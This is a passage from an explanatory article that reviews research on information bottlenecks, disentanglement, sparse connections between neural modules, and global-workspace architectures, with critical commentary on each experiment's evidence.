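4. The loss also includes β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution that produced the message and a fixed distribution, the prior. The usual prior is again a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

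Because ε doesn't depend on the network's weights, the program can calculate how a small change in μ or σ would affect the loss, and train the sender in the ordinary way.

For one unit, the divergence in nats is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²), and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The divergence is zero if μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every input, but then the unit sends only noise. To send anything useful, the sender must move the means for different inputs apart or reduce the noise, and both increase the penalty.

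The penalty agrees with the capacity formula in a simple case. Suppose the means follow a normal distribution around zero with variance 15/16, and the noise has variance 1/16. The signal-to-noise ratio is then 15, for which the capacity formula gives 2 bits. The average penalty is ½(15/16 + 1/16 − 1 + ln 16), about 1.39 nats, which is also 2 bits.

In general, the penalty is only an upper bound on I(X;T). If a unit had μ = 3 and σ = 1 for every input, the penalty would be 4.5 nats, or about 6.5 bits, although the message would reveal nothing about the input. Training discourages this because it raises the loss without improving the answers. The receiver's score gives a lower bound on I(T;Y), since a better receiver might extract more from the same message. The method therefore improves a lower bound on the information bottleneck objective. Here β multiplies the information about X, so a larger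 β means more compression, the reverse of its effect in Tishby's formula.

Alemi and colleagues first tried this on MNIST with a bottleneck of 256 units, and test error was 1.13%, compared with 1.38% for an ordinary network. The best results came when the messages carried roughly 10 to 100 bits. With a larger β, the information fell below log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, and the error rose sharply because the message could no longer distinguish ten digits. A bottleneck of two units did worse than one of 256, so it can help to spread the bits over many units even when a few dozen bits are enough.

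The next experiment used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. An existing network had already reduced each photograph to 1,536 features, and a new classifier with a noisy layer of 1,024 units was trained on those features. With the penalty's weight, β, set to 0.01, the layer carried about 45 bits and the classifier was right 80.12% of the time. With β = 0, the layer carried over 10,000 bits and accuracy was 78.87%. Only the penalty differed between these two runs, so the result is evidence that limiting the information improved accuracy on new photographs. But the gain is small, and the unmodified original network still did slightly better, at 80.4%. The experiment is also weak evidence about discovering structure from pixels, because the original network had extracted most of that structure before the bottleneck.

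The noisy layer also made the classifier harder to trick into giving a chosen label. Alemi and colleagues searched for small changes to 30 photographs that would make a classifier label them "soccer ball". The search always succeeded on the ordinary networks, but on the noisy one it succeeded for only 17 photographs. The noisy classifier still mislabeled the other 13.

In the robustness tests, setting the noise level σ to zero after training made no noticeable difference. The noise had changed what the sender learned to encode, and the receiver didn't need it afterwards. A channel limit that exists only during training can therefore still shape the message a network sends when it is used.

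### Whether noise separates the latent variables

None of these tests measured whether individual units corresponded to individual latent variables. Researchers call a representation disentangled if changing one latent variable, such as the ball's horizontal position, changes one unit and leaves the others nearly unchanged. In the late 2010s, many researchers hoped that a tight, noisy channel would produce disentangled representations without labels.

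The variational autoencoder (VAE) uses the same kind of noisy layer but trains the receiver to rebuild the input. The β-VAE adds an adjustable β, and values above 1 make the channel tighter than in the original. Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, trained both on images of a blob in different positions. The ordinary VAE spread the blob's two coordinates over four units, and at some points a tiny change in one unit made the blob jump. With β = 150, the network used two units and the blob moved smoothly.

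Burgess and colleagues attribute the smoothness to the errors that noise causes. When messages for different images overlap, the receiver sometimes rebuilds the wrong image. The reconstruction error is smallest when the wrong image looks like the right one, so training places similar images next to each other.

They explain the separation by how much each variable affects the pixels. A small error in position ruins many more pixels than a small error in rotation, so position should be encoded more precisely. The β-VAE sets its noise separately for each unit, so it can only give two variables different precision by putting them in different units. But horizontal and vertical position affect the pixels equally, so this argument doesn't explain why the units in the blob experiment would encode them rather than position along the two diagonals.

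To check which variables are worth sending first, Burgess and colleagues increased the capacity from 0.5 to 25 nats. At 3.1 nats (4.5 bits), the rebuilt images showed only a shape's position. Its size appeared by 7.3 nats, its type by 15.4 and its rotation by 23.8. The network received the true variables as its input, so the experiment shows how a network uses limited capacity once it has the variables, but not that it can find them in pixels. The order also depends on how many pixels each variable affects, so in the table game, a change of lighting might be sent before the position of a very small ball.

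*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that no method can use unlabelled data alone to separate the latent variables without further assumptions. Suppose a set of pictures shows a ball whose horizontal and vertical positions are independent and follow the same normal distribution. The ball's positions along the two diagonals are then also independent, with the same distribution, so either pair of coordinates can describe the pictures. A method given only the pictures can't determine which pair generated them. The paper shows that any set of independent continuous variables has infinitely many such substitutes in which every new variable depends on every old one.

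The theorem doesn't rule out success in practice, because a method's built-in preferences may suit the data. So the researchers trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods, seven image datasets, six penalty strengths and 50 random starts for each combination. Two of the methods, including the β-VAE, limit the channel's capacity, and the other four discourage statistical dependence between units.

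The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random start. A lucky start with a poor setting could beat an unlucky start with a good one, and Locatello and colleagues found no way to recognise the lucky starts without the true labels. They also took the method and penalty strength that had scored best on one set of images and used them on another. On the same measure of disentanglement, the resulting model matched or beat a randomly chosen one 59.3% of the time.

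How independent the units appeared depended partly on whether one measured the noisy messages or their means. For most methods, a stronger penalty made the messages less correlated across units but made their means more correlated, and researchers normally use the means as the representation.

Locatello and colleagues also tested whether disentangled representations help a second model learn from fewer examples. They trained simple classifiers to predict the true variables from the representations, and compared accuracy after 100 examples with accuracy after 10,000. Higher disentanglement scores didn't reliably reduce the number of examples the classifiers needed. The researchers caution that few of their models disentangled well, so a method that uses some labels might give a different result. They also suggest using interaction or the order of events in time, which supply information that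 isolated images lack.

More recent work treats the amount of information and its arrangement as separate problems. The objective in *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) has one term for how much information passes and another for how it is distributed over the units. The framework counts a unit as informative only if its average divergence from the prior exceeds a threshold, and the number of informative units is a more useful measure of width than the total number. But the second term is an assumption about the data, and the impossibility result still applies when that assumption is wrong.

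### An experiment with moving systems

Compression is more likely to yield a useful internal model when the data unfold over time, because the latent variables must also predict what comes next. Rajpal and Goodman (2026) used such data in *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks* to argue that a bottleneck is necessary for generalisation.

They simulated six systems, each with three latent variables, and used three for training (Lorenz, Rössler and Sprott B) and three for testing (Chen, Sprott A and Lissajous). Most are chaotic, meaning that small differences grow quickly. They used a random rotation to place each three-dimensional path in a ten-dimensional space, and added noise. The network received these ten numbers and had to predict the next ten. They adjusted the time between samples to make all the systems about equally hard to predict.

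The network had three parts:

- A reservoir of 500 units, connected at random and to one another, retained traces of earlier inputs. Its connections never changed.
- A bottleneck layer computed weighted sums of the reservoir's activity. Backpropagation, the usual method for training deep networks, set its weights.
- A linear readout turned the bottleneck's activity into a prediction. Ridge regression, a standard statistical fit that discourages large weights, set the readout's weights.

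With the bottleneck, the network predicted new rotations of the training systems and the held-out systems with similar errors. Without it, the network fitted the training data but failed on both tests. This is good evidence of out-of-distribution generalisation, at least for one-step predictions.

The effect of width is less favourable to the compression hypothesis. The error kept falling until the bottleneck had ten units, as many as the input, and rose only slightly beyond that. If the best message contained just the latent variables, three units should have been enough. The activity in the ten-unit layer still had about three dimensions, which Rajpal and Goodman interpret as a low-dimensional representation in a layer with more units than it needs.

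Three units couldn't suffice because the readout is linear and stays the same for every rotation. With three units, all its predictions lie in a single three-dimensional slice of the output space, and a new rotation generally puts the system in another slice, which the readout can't reach. Because the readout is fixed, the message must also contain the rotation in some form, or the readout couldn't produce different outputs for different rotations.

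At ten units, the layer no longer restricts what the network can compute. A linear layer followed by a linear readout is equivalent to a single weight matrix from 500 reservoir units to ten outputs, and a ten-unit layer can produce any such matrix. The network without the bottleneck could in principle make the same predictions, so the difference must come from how the weights were learned.

The comparison is seriously confounded because the bottleneck was the only part trained by backpropagation. Removing it left a fixed reservoir and a regression, so we can't tell whether the successful network generalised because its channel was narrow or simply because it had a trained representation. Removing the layer also increased the readout from 100 weights to 5,000, and a smaller readout may need fewer examples. That would be an advantage of a narrow layer, but it wouldn't depend on discovering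 three latent variables.

A fairer control would train an unrestricted layer by backpropagation on the same data. The layers wider than ten come closest to this, and they did only slightly worse. So the experiment is much stronger evidence that learning a representation helps than that narrowing the channel does, and it does not show that an information bottleneck is necessary.

Rajpal and Goodman also tested recovery with canonical correlation analysis, which finds the weighted sums of two sets of variables that correlate most strongly. The bottleneck's three main directions of activity matched the true latent variables most closely at a width of ten, which shows that the layer kept those variables in an easily readable form. But for any single rotation, the ten inputs are already weighted sums of the latent variables plus noise, so a linear method could also recover the latent variables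 directly from the input.

The network also can't feed each prediction back in as its next input, so it can't simulate a system forward. This limits its use as an internal model, because a controller that plans several moves ahead would need to do that.

### Causal emergence and invariance to the reservoir

Rajpal and Goodman also wanted a measure that would show when a useful representation forms. They chose causal emergence, which compares how well a summary of a system predicts its own future with how well the system's parts predict it. In a flock, for example, the centre may be a better guide to the flock's next movement than any single bird. Let V be the bottleneck's three main directions of activity, and Uᵢ the activity of reservoir unit i. The measure is

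Ψ = I(Vₜ;Vₜ₊₁) − Σᵢ I(Uᵢ,ₜ;Vₜ₊₁)

The first term measures how much information the summary carries about its own next state. The sum totals the information that each reservoir unit alone carries about that state. During training, the prediction error fell steadily, while Ψ first fell and then rose. Networks with higher Ψ at the end of training tended to predict better.

A positive Ψ is sufficient for causal emergence by this definition, but the sum it subtracts counts shared information repeatedly. If 500 units all provided the same 0.1 bits, the sum would be 50 bits, although the units together provided only 0.1. Ψ can therefore be negative in a large network whether or not the summary is emergent, and only changes in Ψ are easy to interpret. Although the name refers to causal emergence, Ψ is calculated from statistical dependence in recorded activity, without any intervention, so it can't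 replace changing a message and observing what the receiver does. Rajpal and Goodman leave open whether emergence is necessary for generalisation.

A similar fall and rise appeared in recordings from the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex of eight rats learning a maze. The summary came from a network with its own bottleneck, trained to predict each rat's position and velocity from its neurons. The result suggests a common pattern in learning, but it can't show that a bottleneck exists between the two brain regions, because the network's bottleneck was part of the analysis.

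In a follow-up, *Invariance before structure*, Rajpal and Goodman (2026) examined whether the learned representation depends on the particular reservoir. They trained 100 versions in each of 20 groups, varying reservoir settings such as connection strength and unit speed but keeping the bottleneck at ten units. For each version, they measured how much information the representation carried about the true latent variables. They then calculated how much information this figure carried about the reservoir's settings, and divided it by the amount carried by the reservoir's own activity. Their measure, Λ, is 1 minus this ratio, so a value of 1 means that the figure carries no detectable information about the settings.

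Λ rose from about 0.78 to 0.96 on the training systems and also rose on the test systems. Half of its total change had occurred by about epoch 8, where an epoch is one round of training. Ψ fell until about epoch 10, then rose, and was halfway through that rise only by about epoch 40. Rajpal and Goodman conclude that networks first become less dependent on the details of the reservoir and then learn the structure of the task.

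They tested this with scrambled targets. Some networks had to predict values from the same sequence in random order, and others had to predict values from a different sequence, so neither task had the normal relation between present and future. Λ still rose to about 0.85, so a little under half of its usual increase didn't require a meaningful task. Ψ fell as before but didn't recover. Because the architecture and training procedure were otherwise the same, these controls make it much more plausible that the late rise in Ψ reflects learning about time. But Ψ was negative throughout, so it never met the measure's sufficient condition for emergence.

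A high Λ does not mean that the networks' messages agree. Two networks could carry equal amounts of information about the latent variables in quite different codes, and Λ would not reflect the difference. A readout trained on one might then fail completely with the other. Testing whether the modules are interchangeable would require swapping them and measuring the predictions.

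## Few connections between modules

A designer can also leave the modules wide and cut most of the connections between them, hoping that modules which can exchange very little will divide the work. Such a designer is trying to get functional modularity from structural modularity. Structural modularity is the degree to which a network's wiring forms dense groups with few links between them. Functional modularity, or specialisation, is the degree to which each group does its own part of a task. Neuroscientists can see structural modularity in maps of the brain's connections, but it may not imply functional modularity.

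Gabriel Béna and Dan Goodman tested this inference in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (*Nature Communications*, January 2025). Their networks were small enough that they could set the connections exactly and then measure what information each part held.

### Two modules that need one bit from each other

In the main experiment, each network had two modules of 25 neurons. Every neuron received the previous outputs of all the neurons in its own module, so a module could hold information over time. Each module received an image of one handwritten digit for a few time steps, during which the modules could also influence each other through the links between them.

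The network had to report the first of the two digits if one was odd and the other even, and the second digit otherwise. Given 3 and 8, it should answer 3, and given 3 and 7, it should answer 7. The networks also learned the reverse rule, which kept the two digits equally important. A module that recognises its own digit needs only one more bit, the parity of the other digit, to determine whether its own is the answer. The task therefore has an obvious division of labour but doesn't require it, because both modules could learn to recognise both digits.

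Each module scored the ten possible answers, and the network used the answer from the module that gave the highest single score. Training could correct the other module only through the connections between the two.

### How separate the wiring is

The usual measure of structural modularity, Q, starts with the share of links that stay inside modules. It subtracts the share we would expect if someone rewired the network at random while each neuron kept its number of links. Let p be the fraction of possible links between the modules that exist. Two modules of n neurons have 2n² links inside them and 2pn² links between them, so the share inside is 1/(1 + p). Random rewiring would leave half the links inside. This gives

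Q = 1/(1 + p) − 1/2 = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

With 25 neurons in each module, there are 625 possible links in each direction.

| p | Links in each direction | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 625 | 0 |
| 0.5 | about 312 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | about 62 | 0.41 |
| 0.01 | about 6 | 0.49 |
| 0.0016 | 1 | 0.498 |

Béna and Goodman treat a modularity score Q above 0.4 as very modular. Q can't exceed 0.5 for two modules, so cutting the links between them from 62 to one raises Q by only 0.09.

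### How specialised the modules are

They trained each network, froze it, and measured specialisation in three ways:

- For probing, they trained a separate network to name one of the digits from the activity of one module.
- For ablation, they trained a readout to name the digits from both modules together, then silenced one module and recorded how much accuracy fell for each digit.
- For correlation, they compared a module's activity on pairs of trials that shared one digit. A module that deals with that digit should respond similarly on both trials, whatever the other digit is.

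They rescaled each result so that 0 meant no relation between the module and the digit, and 1 meant a perfect one. A module's specialisation is its rescaled result for one digit minus its rescaled result for the other. Suppose a probe correctly identifies a module's own digit 95% of the time and the other digit 55% of the time. Guessing would be right 10% of the time, so the rescaled values are 0.94 and 0.5, and the difference is 0.44. If the other module has the same results with the digits swapped, the whole network also scores 0.44.

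Even with the ideal division of labour, the network would score about 0.89 rather than 1. If a module encodes only that the other digit is odd, five candidates remain, so a probe could identify that digit 20% of the time.

### Weak specialisation until the links are nearly gone

Networks with a Q above 0.4 specialised only weakly. All three measures rose sharply only as Q approached its maximum. This is a strong counterexample to the claim that modular wiring guarantees modular function, because the task was designed to be easy to divide.

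The rise looks sharp partly because the whole range from 62 links to one falls within roughly the top fifth of Q's scale. Béna and Goodman found the relationship clearer when they plotted specialisation against p on a logarithmic axis, where specialisation drops as communication becomes dense. The rise near the maximum therefore needn't mark a threshold at which modules suddenly separate.

The number of links, like the width of a layer, is a poor measure of capacity. Each link transmits a real number at every time step, so six links could in principle transmit the whole digit many times over. The experiment limits the number of links, but how much information they carry depends on what the network learns to send through them.

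An early version of *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, a 2021 preprint, used modules of 100 neurons. It measured specialisation with weight masks, which select the existing connections a network needs for one sub-task, instead of ablation. Specialisation appeared only when p fell below about 0.01, where Q passes 0.49. At that p, modules of 100 neurons have 100 links in each direction, while the smaller modules have six. Two networks with the same Q can therefore have very different numbers of links between their modules.

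The preprint also offers a reason why such extreme sparsity was necessary. The modules had to exchange only one bit, so even a sparse connection could carry more information than they needed. It proposes varying how much information a task requires and checking whether the level of sparsity at which modules specialise changes as well. Without that experiment, there is no basis for applying the 1% figure to other tasks.

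### Other conditions for specialisation

Béna and Goodman then varied the task, the size of the modules and the layout. Specialisation depended on whether the two sub-tasks were separate. When they made the two digits match more often, specialisation disappeared, because each digit gave a lot of information about the other. Some of this drop may come from the measurement, since a probe can predict both digits from a module that encodes only one if the two usually match. When the modules instead received letters from two separate sets, they specialised more strongly.

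The resource that most affected specialisation depended on which digits each module received. When each module received only its own digit, the number of links mattered most, because a module could get information about the other digit only through them. When both modules received both digits, specialisation was much lower and module size mattered most. The modules divided the work when they became too small for either to recognise both digits. This result is the most direct support for the idea that scarcity produces specialisation, because the inputs did not assign a digit to either module.

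Modules specialised more when they shared a readout that combined their activity into one answer. Adding a narrow five-neuron layer before the output also increased specialisation. With separate readouts, one module often learned both digits and made all the decisions, while the other supplied context. Béna and Goodman acknowledge that this is also a division of labour, though their measures don't detect it.

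Specialisation also changed within a single trial. With unchanging pictures and many links, it fell as soon as the modules began to communicate and then stayed level. With noisy pictures, each time step brought new information about the digits, which made further communication useful, and specialisation continued to fall. In another version, the digits appeared at random times. While only one was visible, both modules came to represent it. Once both were visible, each module specialised in its own digit before the difference faded again. How specialised a module appears can therefore depend on when it is measured.

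A network with two modules suits this kind of test because the experimenters control p, the module size and the overlap between the digits, so they can attribute a change in specialisation to the variable they changed. One counterexample is also enough to refute a general guarantee. But they fixed the boundary between the modules in advance and measured specialisation only across it, so they would miss a function spread over parts of both. They used only supervised training with backpropagation. They also didn't test whether specialised networks handle new combinations better, so their results concern what can be recovered from each module, not transfer.

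### When separate modules generalise

*On the Specialization of Neural Modules* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2024) studies transfer, mostly with mathematics. In its example, an agent has to find one of eight objects. Three inputs describe the object's features (large or small, square or circle, red or blue). Eight other inputs identify the object, with each active for only one. The agent must produce both a series of turns that depends on the features and a memorised routine unique to the object.

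A network that works out the turns from the features alone can handle a new object, because it has already learned the features from other objects. A name tag is useless for a new object. Jarvis and colleagues call the mapping systematic if it uses only the features. The network must see all eight objects to learn all eight name tags, but it can learn the three features from three suitable objects. Three objects chosen at random are suitable 57% of the time, and four are enough 91% of the time.

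They analysed linear networks, whose course of training they could calculate exactly. Gradient descent strengthens the weights on every input correlated with the right answer, so a fully connected network learns to use the features and the name tags. For the smallest case, with one name tag per object, their equations imply that a fully trained network takes eight ninths of each feature-based answer from the features and one ninth from the tag.

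Giving each kind of output its own hidden layer didn't solve the problem, because the tags still reached the layer that computed the turns. The network became fully systematic only when its two halves had separate inputs as well as separate outputs.

The definition is strict because it counts any reliance on the tags as failure. By the same equations, a network trained on all 1,024 objects that ten features can describe would take only one part in 1,025 from the tags, which would seldom matter. The theorem is therefore stronger evidence that training mixes everything it is given than that the mixture is always harmful.

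An experiment with images suggests that the mixing can harm generalisation. Jarvis and colleagues placed three handwritten digits side by side to form a number from 0 to 999. They trained image networks to name each digit separately and also to pick the whole number out of 1,000 labels. In an ordinary network, learning the digits was tied to learning the whole numbers, and neither generalised well. Another network had two parallel halves, each with half the filters and its own kind of label. The half that named separate digits had almost no error on training or test images.

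These halves never exchange messages, so the result concerns a module's inputs and what it is trained to do, not how many bits pass between modules. It is consistent with Béna and Goodman's finding that separate inputs encourage specialisation and that leaks reduce it. But the experimenters had to know in advance which labels belonged together, which is much of what a bottleneck is supposed to help a network discover.

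### Larger networks

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, tried to limit the connections between parts of larger networks during training. They divided a layer's neurons into four equal groups and trained the network to keep its connection strength within those groups. They did this with image classifiers and the language models GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma, then switched groups on and off to test what each could do.

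The separated groups were no more specialised than comparable groups in ordinary networks. In the image classifiers, one group could be both necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks, but groups in ordinary classifiers also favoured particular classes. In the language models, the researchers found hardly any specialisation with or without separation. Separation did make circuits, the parts of a network responsible for particular behaviours, smaller in an image classifier. Smaller circuits make a computation easier to trace, even if no group has an identifiable function.

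Golechha and colleagues chose arbitrary blocks of neurons as groups and note that specialisation may exist at another level of detail. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) instead used an algorithm to find groups in trained networks, and reported some evidence that those groups were specialised.

In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) compared separated wiring with making modules compete to be used, which is related to competition for slots in a shared memory. To create competition, they divided a layer of 512 units into four modules and let only the most active one pass on its output for each photograph. Extra terms in the training loss rewarded a clear choice for each photograph and even use of the modules overall. On photographs in 100 categories, the choice of module carried 0.649 nats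 of information about the category, out of a possible 1.39, compared with 0.049 with separated wiring and 0.036 in an ordinary network. Accuracy was about 58 to 59% in all three networks.

This comparison favours competition, because only the network with competition was rewarded during training for informative choices of module. Ablation gave more mixed results. Rossigneux and Haroun silenced each module and compared the loss of accuracy on the categories that mainly used it with the loss on other categories. In the same layer, the difference was 11.0 percentage points with competition, 10.6 in the ordinary network and 21.9 with separated wiring. In the next layer, competition produced the largest difference, 18.2 points, compared with 13.9 for separated wiring.

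Separated wiring produced differences in function, but a few modules dominated most of the categories, while competition spread the categories almost evenly over all four modules. The three measures agreed in the two-module networks, but in the four-module networks the choice of measure changes which method looks best.

Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, trained a network to do five calculations on a pair of binary numbers, a and b: a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). They penalised the strength of every connection and didn't define any modules in advance. After training, they silenced each connection in turn to find which ones mattered for each calculation. A subnetwork with only the connections important for one calculation could still do that calculation, but did worse on the others.

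Specialisation developed mainly in the deeper layers, while the first layer remained mostly shared. A connection scores higher when its influence is concentrated on fewer calculations. The median score in the deepest hidden layer was 0.883 with a strong penalty and 0.277 without one. The L2 penalty, which shrinks connections without pushing them to zero, had a much weaker effect. These comparisons show that the first penalty changed the network's organisation, but the five calculations also had separate outputs, which gave the deeper layers an existing division to follow.

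Shi and colleagues then recombined the extracted parts. They fed the addition part's result and the input a into the multiplication part, and obtained a(a + b) without retraining. This also worked for networks trained without the penalty, though their parts were much larger. The experimenters supplied the binary format in which one part passed its result to the next. The original network had already learned a(a + b) directly, so the test shows reuse of learned parts only on a familiar problem.

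## A small shared workspace that modules compete to write to

Shi and colleagues could recombine the parts of their network because they supplied the format for passing results from one part to the next. A shared workspace is a way to make modules learn a common format during training. All the modules write to and read from the same small memory, so a message that only one module can decode is of little use.

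The design comes from global workspace theory. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, explain that specialised circuits for vision, language or movement mostly work without awareness, and that we become conscious of something when it enters the workspace and every circuit can use it. The workspace holds little at once. Most estimates put human working memory at three or four items, and attending to one thing can delay the perception of another by hundreds of milliseconds. Information enters the workspace abruptly. About 250 milliseconds after a stimulus we notice, brain activity amplifies itself and spreads widely, which the theory calls ignition. If the stimulus is too weak to notice, the activity stays local and dies away. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) describes attention as the policy that admits information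 to the workspace, and working memory as the capacity to keep it there.

### How modules write and read

Goyal and colleagues took the small store, the competition for entry and the broadcast from this theory, and added them to several existing kinds of network. One kind consists of recurrent independent mechanisms, which are modules that each keep their own state over time. A typical version had six modules with 85 numbers each, and a workspace of four slots. Each time step has three stages:

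1. Every module compares its state with the new input. The modules with the best matches update their states, and the rest stay as they were.
2. The selected modules compete to write to the slots.
3. All the modules read from the slots and adjust their states.

In the original version, modules exchanged information directly in pairs instead of through slots. Goyal and colleagues also added a workspace to transformers, the networks behind most language models. In their transformers, each position in the input, such as one patch of an image, acts as a module, and the stages repeat at every layer.

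Let M be a matrix with one row for each slot, and R a matrix with one row for each module's state. The new content of the slots is

M′ = softmax( (M W₁)(R W₂)ᵀ / √d ) R W₃

Training sets the matrices W₁, W₂ and W₃. The product of M W₁ and R W₂ gives a score for every pair of slot and module. Dividing by √d, where d is the length of the vectors compared, stops the scores from growing with d. Softmax turns each slot's scores into positive weights that add up to one. The slot then receives the weighted average of the modules' messages, R W₃.

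Suppose three modules score 2, 1 and 0 for the same slot. In soft competition, their weights are 67%, 24% and 9%, so even the lowest-scoring module has some influence. In top-k competition, only the k highest-scoring modules can write. With k = 2, the weights would be 73% and 27%, and the third module would contribute nothing.

The previous content of a slot affects what enters it next, because M appears in the scores. A gate also decides how much of the old content to keep:

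Mₜ = I × tanh(M′) + F × Mₜ₋₁

The network computes I and F, two numbers between 0 and 1, from the current input and the old memory. They could let a slot retain a ball's position while something hides the ball.

Reading works the other way round. The network scores each slot j against module k's state hₖ, turns the scores into weights sₖⱼ, and adds the weighted content vⱼ of the slots:

hₖ ← hₖ + Σⱼ sₖⱼ vⱼ

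All the modules see the same slots, but each can combine them differently.

### How small the workspace is

If n modules all attend to one another, each step requires n² comparisons. Writing to and reading from a workspace with m slots requires about 2nm. In one of the image tests, with 256 patches and eight slots, this reduces the number of comparisons from 65,536 to 4,096. The workspace saves comparisons only if there are more than twice as many modules as slots.

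Each slot is a vector, so the number of slots doesn't determine the workspace's capacity in bits. In an experiment with images of digits, Goyal and colleagues used four modules of 40 numbers each and two slots of 160 numbers each, so the workspace could hold twice as many numbers as the four modules combined. Having few slots limits how many different mixtures of messages get through, which is a weaker restriction than the word "bottleneck" suggests.

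### Bouncing balls

The clearest evidence that the size of the workspace matters comes from an experiment in which a network had to predict the next frame in videos of balls bouncing and colliding in a box. Goyal and colleagues started with SCOFF, a modular network whose modules exchange information in pairs, and replaced that exchange with a workspace. They used the adjusted Rand index, which compares two groupings of the same items, to measure how well the network assigned different balls to different parts of its state. A score of 1 means the groupings agree perfectly, and a score of about 0 is expected by chance.

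| Workspace | Object separation (adjusted Rand index) | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.276 | 0.083 |
| 2 slots | 0.154 | 0.135 |
| 4 slots | 0.487 | 0.059 |
| 5 slots | 0.915 | 0.035 |
| 8 slots | 0.891 | 0.039 |
| 10 slots | 0.351 | 0.080 |

The network did worse with two slots than with no workspace. With five or eight slots it separated the balls almost perfectly, but with ten it lost most of the gain. Goyal and colleagues take the decline at ten slots as support for limiting the channel. Across all six networks, the better a network separated the balls, the better it predicted.

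This pattern fits the view that the best bottleneck is the tightest one that still lets the network do its task. But the drop between eight and ten slots is surprisingly steep for a 25% increase in size, especially since training could in principle have left two slots unused. Perhaps the larger workspace was harder to train, rather than letting irrelevant detail through. That would still be a practical reason to keep the workspace small. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

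Goyal and colleagues ran a related test that is closer to what we want from an internal model. They showed networks ten real frames, then had them predict the next 35 steps using their own predictions as input, which Rajpal and Goodman's network couldn't do. Recurrent independent mechanisms with a workspace predicted more accurately than the same modules without one, and their advantage grew with the number of steps and balls.

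### Tracking, digits and Atari games

The benefit was much smaller in CATER, a set of videos in which objects slide about on a 6-by-6 grid and sometimes cover one another. The network has to name the cell that holds a particular object at the end. An ordinary transformer was right 70.83% of the time, compared with 71.33% for one with a workspace and soft competition, and 71.07% when only five positions could write to the workspace. The reported margins, 0.44 points for the ordinary transformer and 0.34 for soft competition, are about as large as the difference between the two. The workspace was also hardly a bottleneck, because the videos entered the network as ten positions and the workspace had eight slots. At that size, a workspace takes 160 comparisons and direct attention takes only 100.

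In the digit experiment, a network drew images of four random handwritten digits, pixel by pixel, and Goyal and colleagues mapped which of its four modules were active at each pixel. Without a workspace, one module was active everywhere. With a workspace, one module covered the centres of the digits, another the gaps between them, and a third the areas above and below them. The prediction loss on new images also fell, from 0.000050 to 0.000042. The modules appear to divide the image between them, but the maps come from four images and show only when a module was active. Béna and Goodman's ablation test would have shown whether the network needed each module for its own region.

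The Atari experiment measured transfer between games. A network with ten modules learned one of three games, such as Pong, and then trained for another ten million steps on one of twelve others. Over 36 pairs of games, the median score with a workspace was 1.13 times the score without it on the first game and 1.11 times on the second. Goyal and colleagues attribute the gains to better transfer and less forgetting, presumably from a better division of knowledge among the modules. A network that learned every game faster could produce similar ratios, so telling the two explanations apart would require a control group that learned only the second game.

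### Whether the limit itself helps

A workspace restricts communication, but it also gives the network a memory that persists from layer to layer and lets several modules affect each other through one slot. Goyal and colleagues tried to separate these effects with Sort-of-CLEVR, a set of simple pictures, each containing six coloured shapes, with questions such as which shape is closest to the red one.

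Resetting the workspace at every layer made the network learn much more slowly, so part of the benefit comes from memory that persists between layers. Removing the workspace and applying ordinary attention twice in each layer, which lets information from several positions combine without a shared store, significantly reduced performance.

The most relevant comparison for the bottleneck hypothesis is with a network that had both a workspace and ordinary attention, so its modules could also exchange information directly and without restriction. If the workspace helped only by providing a shared memory, this network should have done at least as well as the one with the workspace alone. Instead, it learned more slowly and generalised less well, which suggests that removing direct exchange helped, at least on one task with simple pictures.

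A narrow middle stage isn't enough by itself, though. The Set Transformer also passes information between positions through a small set of vectors, but it starts from the same learned vectors for every input and doesn't carry the result from one layer to the next. It scored 65.3% on CATER, more than five points below the ordinary transformer. Any advantage of a workspace must depend on what it can retain and how it selects its contents, as well as on its size.

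### Finding the right division of labour

Competition for slots encourages modules to specialise but doesn't determine which module does what. *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (Mittal et al., 2022) studied this with artificial data that followed known rules, so the researchers could tell which division of labour was right. Modular networks did best when they assigned each rule to its own module. Networks that learned the assignment through ordinary training specialised less well and performed worse. This suggests that a modular design can be worthwhile even when training doesn't find the best way to use it.

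Rossigneux and Haroun found that competing modules specialised more, on one measure, than modules with separated wiring. They explain that a module that responds slightly more strongly than the others gets more examples, so it learns more and wins more often, until it handles every example. They prevented this by rewarding even use of the modules. The reward did not use category labels, yet photographs from related categories went to the same module about three times as often as chance would predict. Their modules competed to process photographs but shared no memory, so competition can produce specialisation without a workspace.

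They also trained a version with the same rewards in which all the modules stayed active, and after training let only the winning module act. These modules had specialised too, but they relied on one another and worked poorly alone, so a specialised module cannot always be removed and reused. The same could happen with soft competition for slots, where even the weakest module contributes something to every message.

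### Joining modules after training

A workspace can also connect modules that have already learned separate tasks, an idea Rufin VanRullen and Ryota Kanai proposed in 2021 as the global latent workspace. Suppose one network represents pictures and another represents sentences. New networks learn to translate each one's representations into a shared space and back. Matched pairs, such as a picture and its caption, show which representations should correspond. Unmatched examples help too, because translating a picture's representation into the sentence network's format and back should return the original representation.

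VanRullen's group later found that such round trips reduced the number of matched pairs needed. In another experiment, they trained a controller on the shared representation of a scene described by a list of its properties, such as positions. The controller could then act from camera images without further training, and one trained on images could act from property lists. This transfer supports the claim that a shared format makes modules interchangeable, but it seems to depend crucially on translation in both directions, and the group didn't test whether a small workspace transfers better than a large one.

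### A workspace that nobody designed

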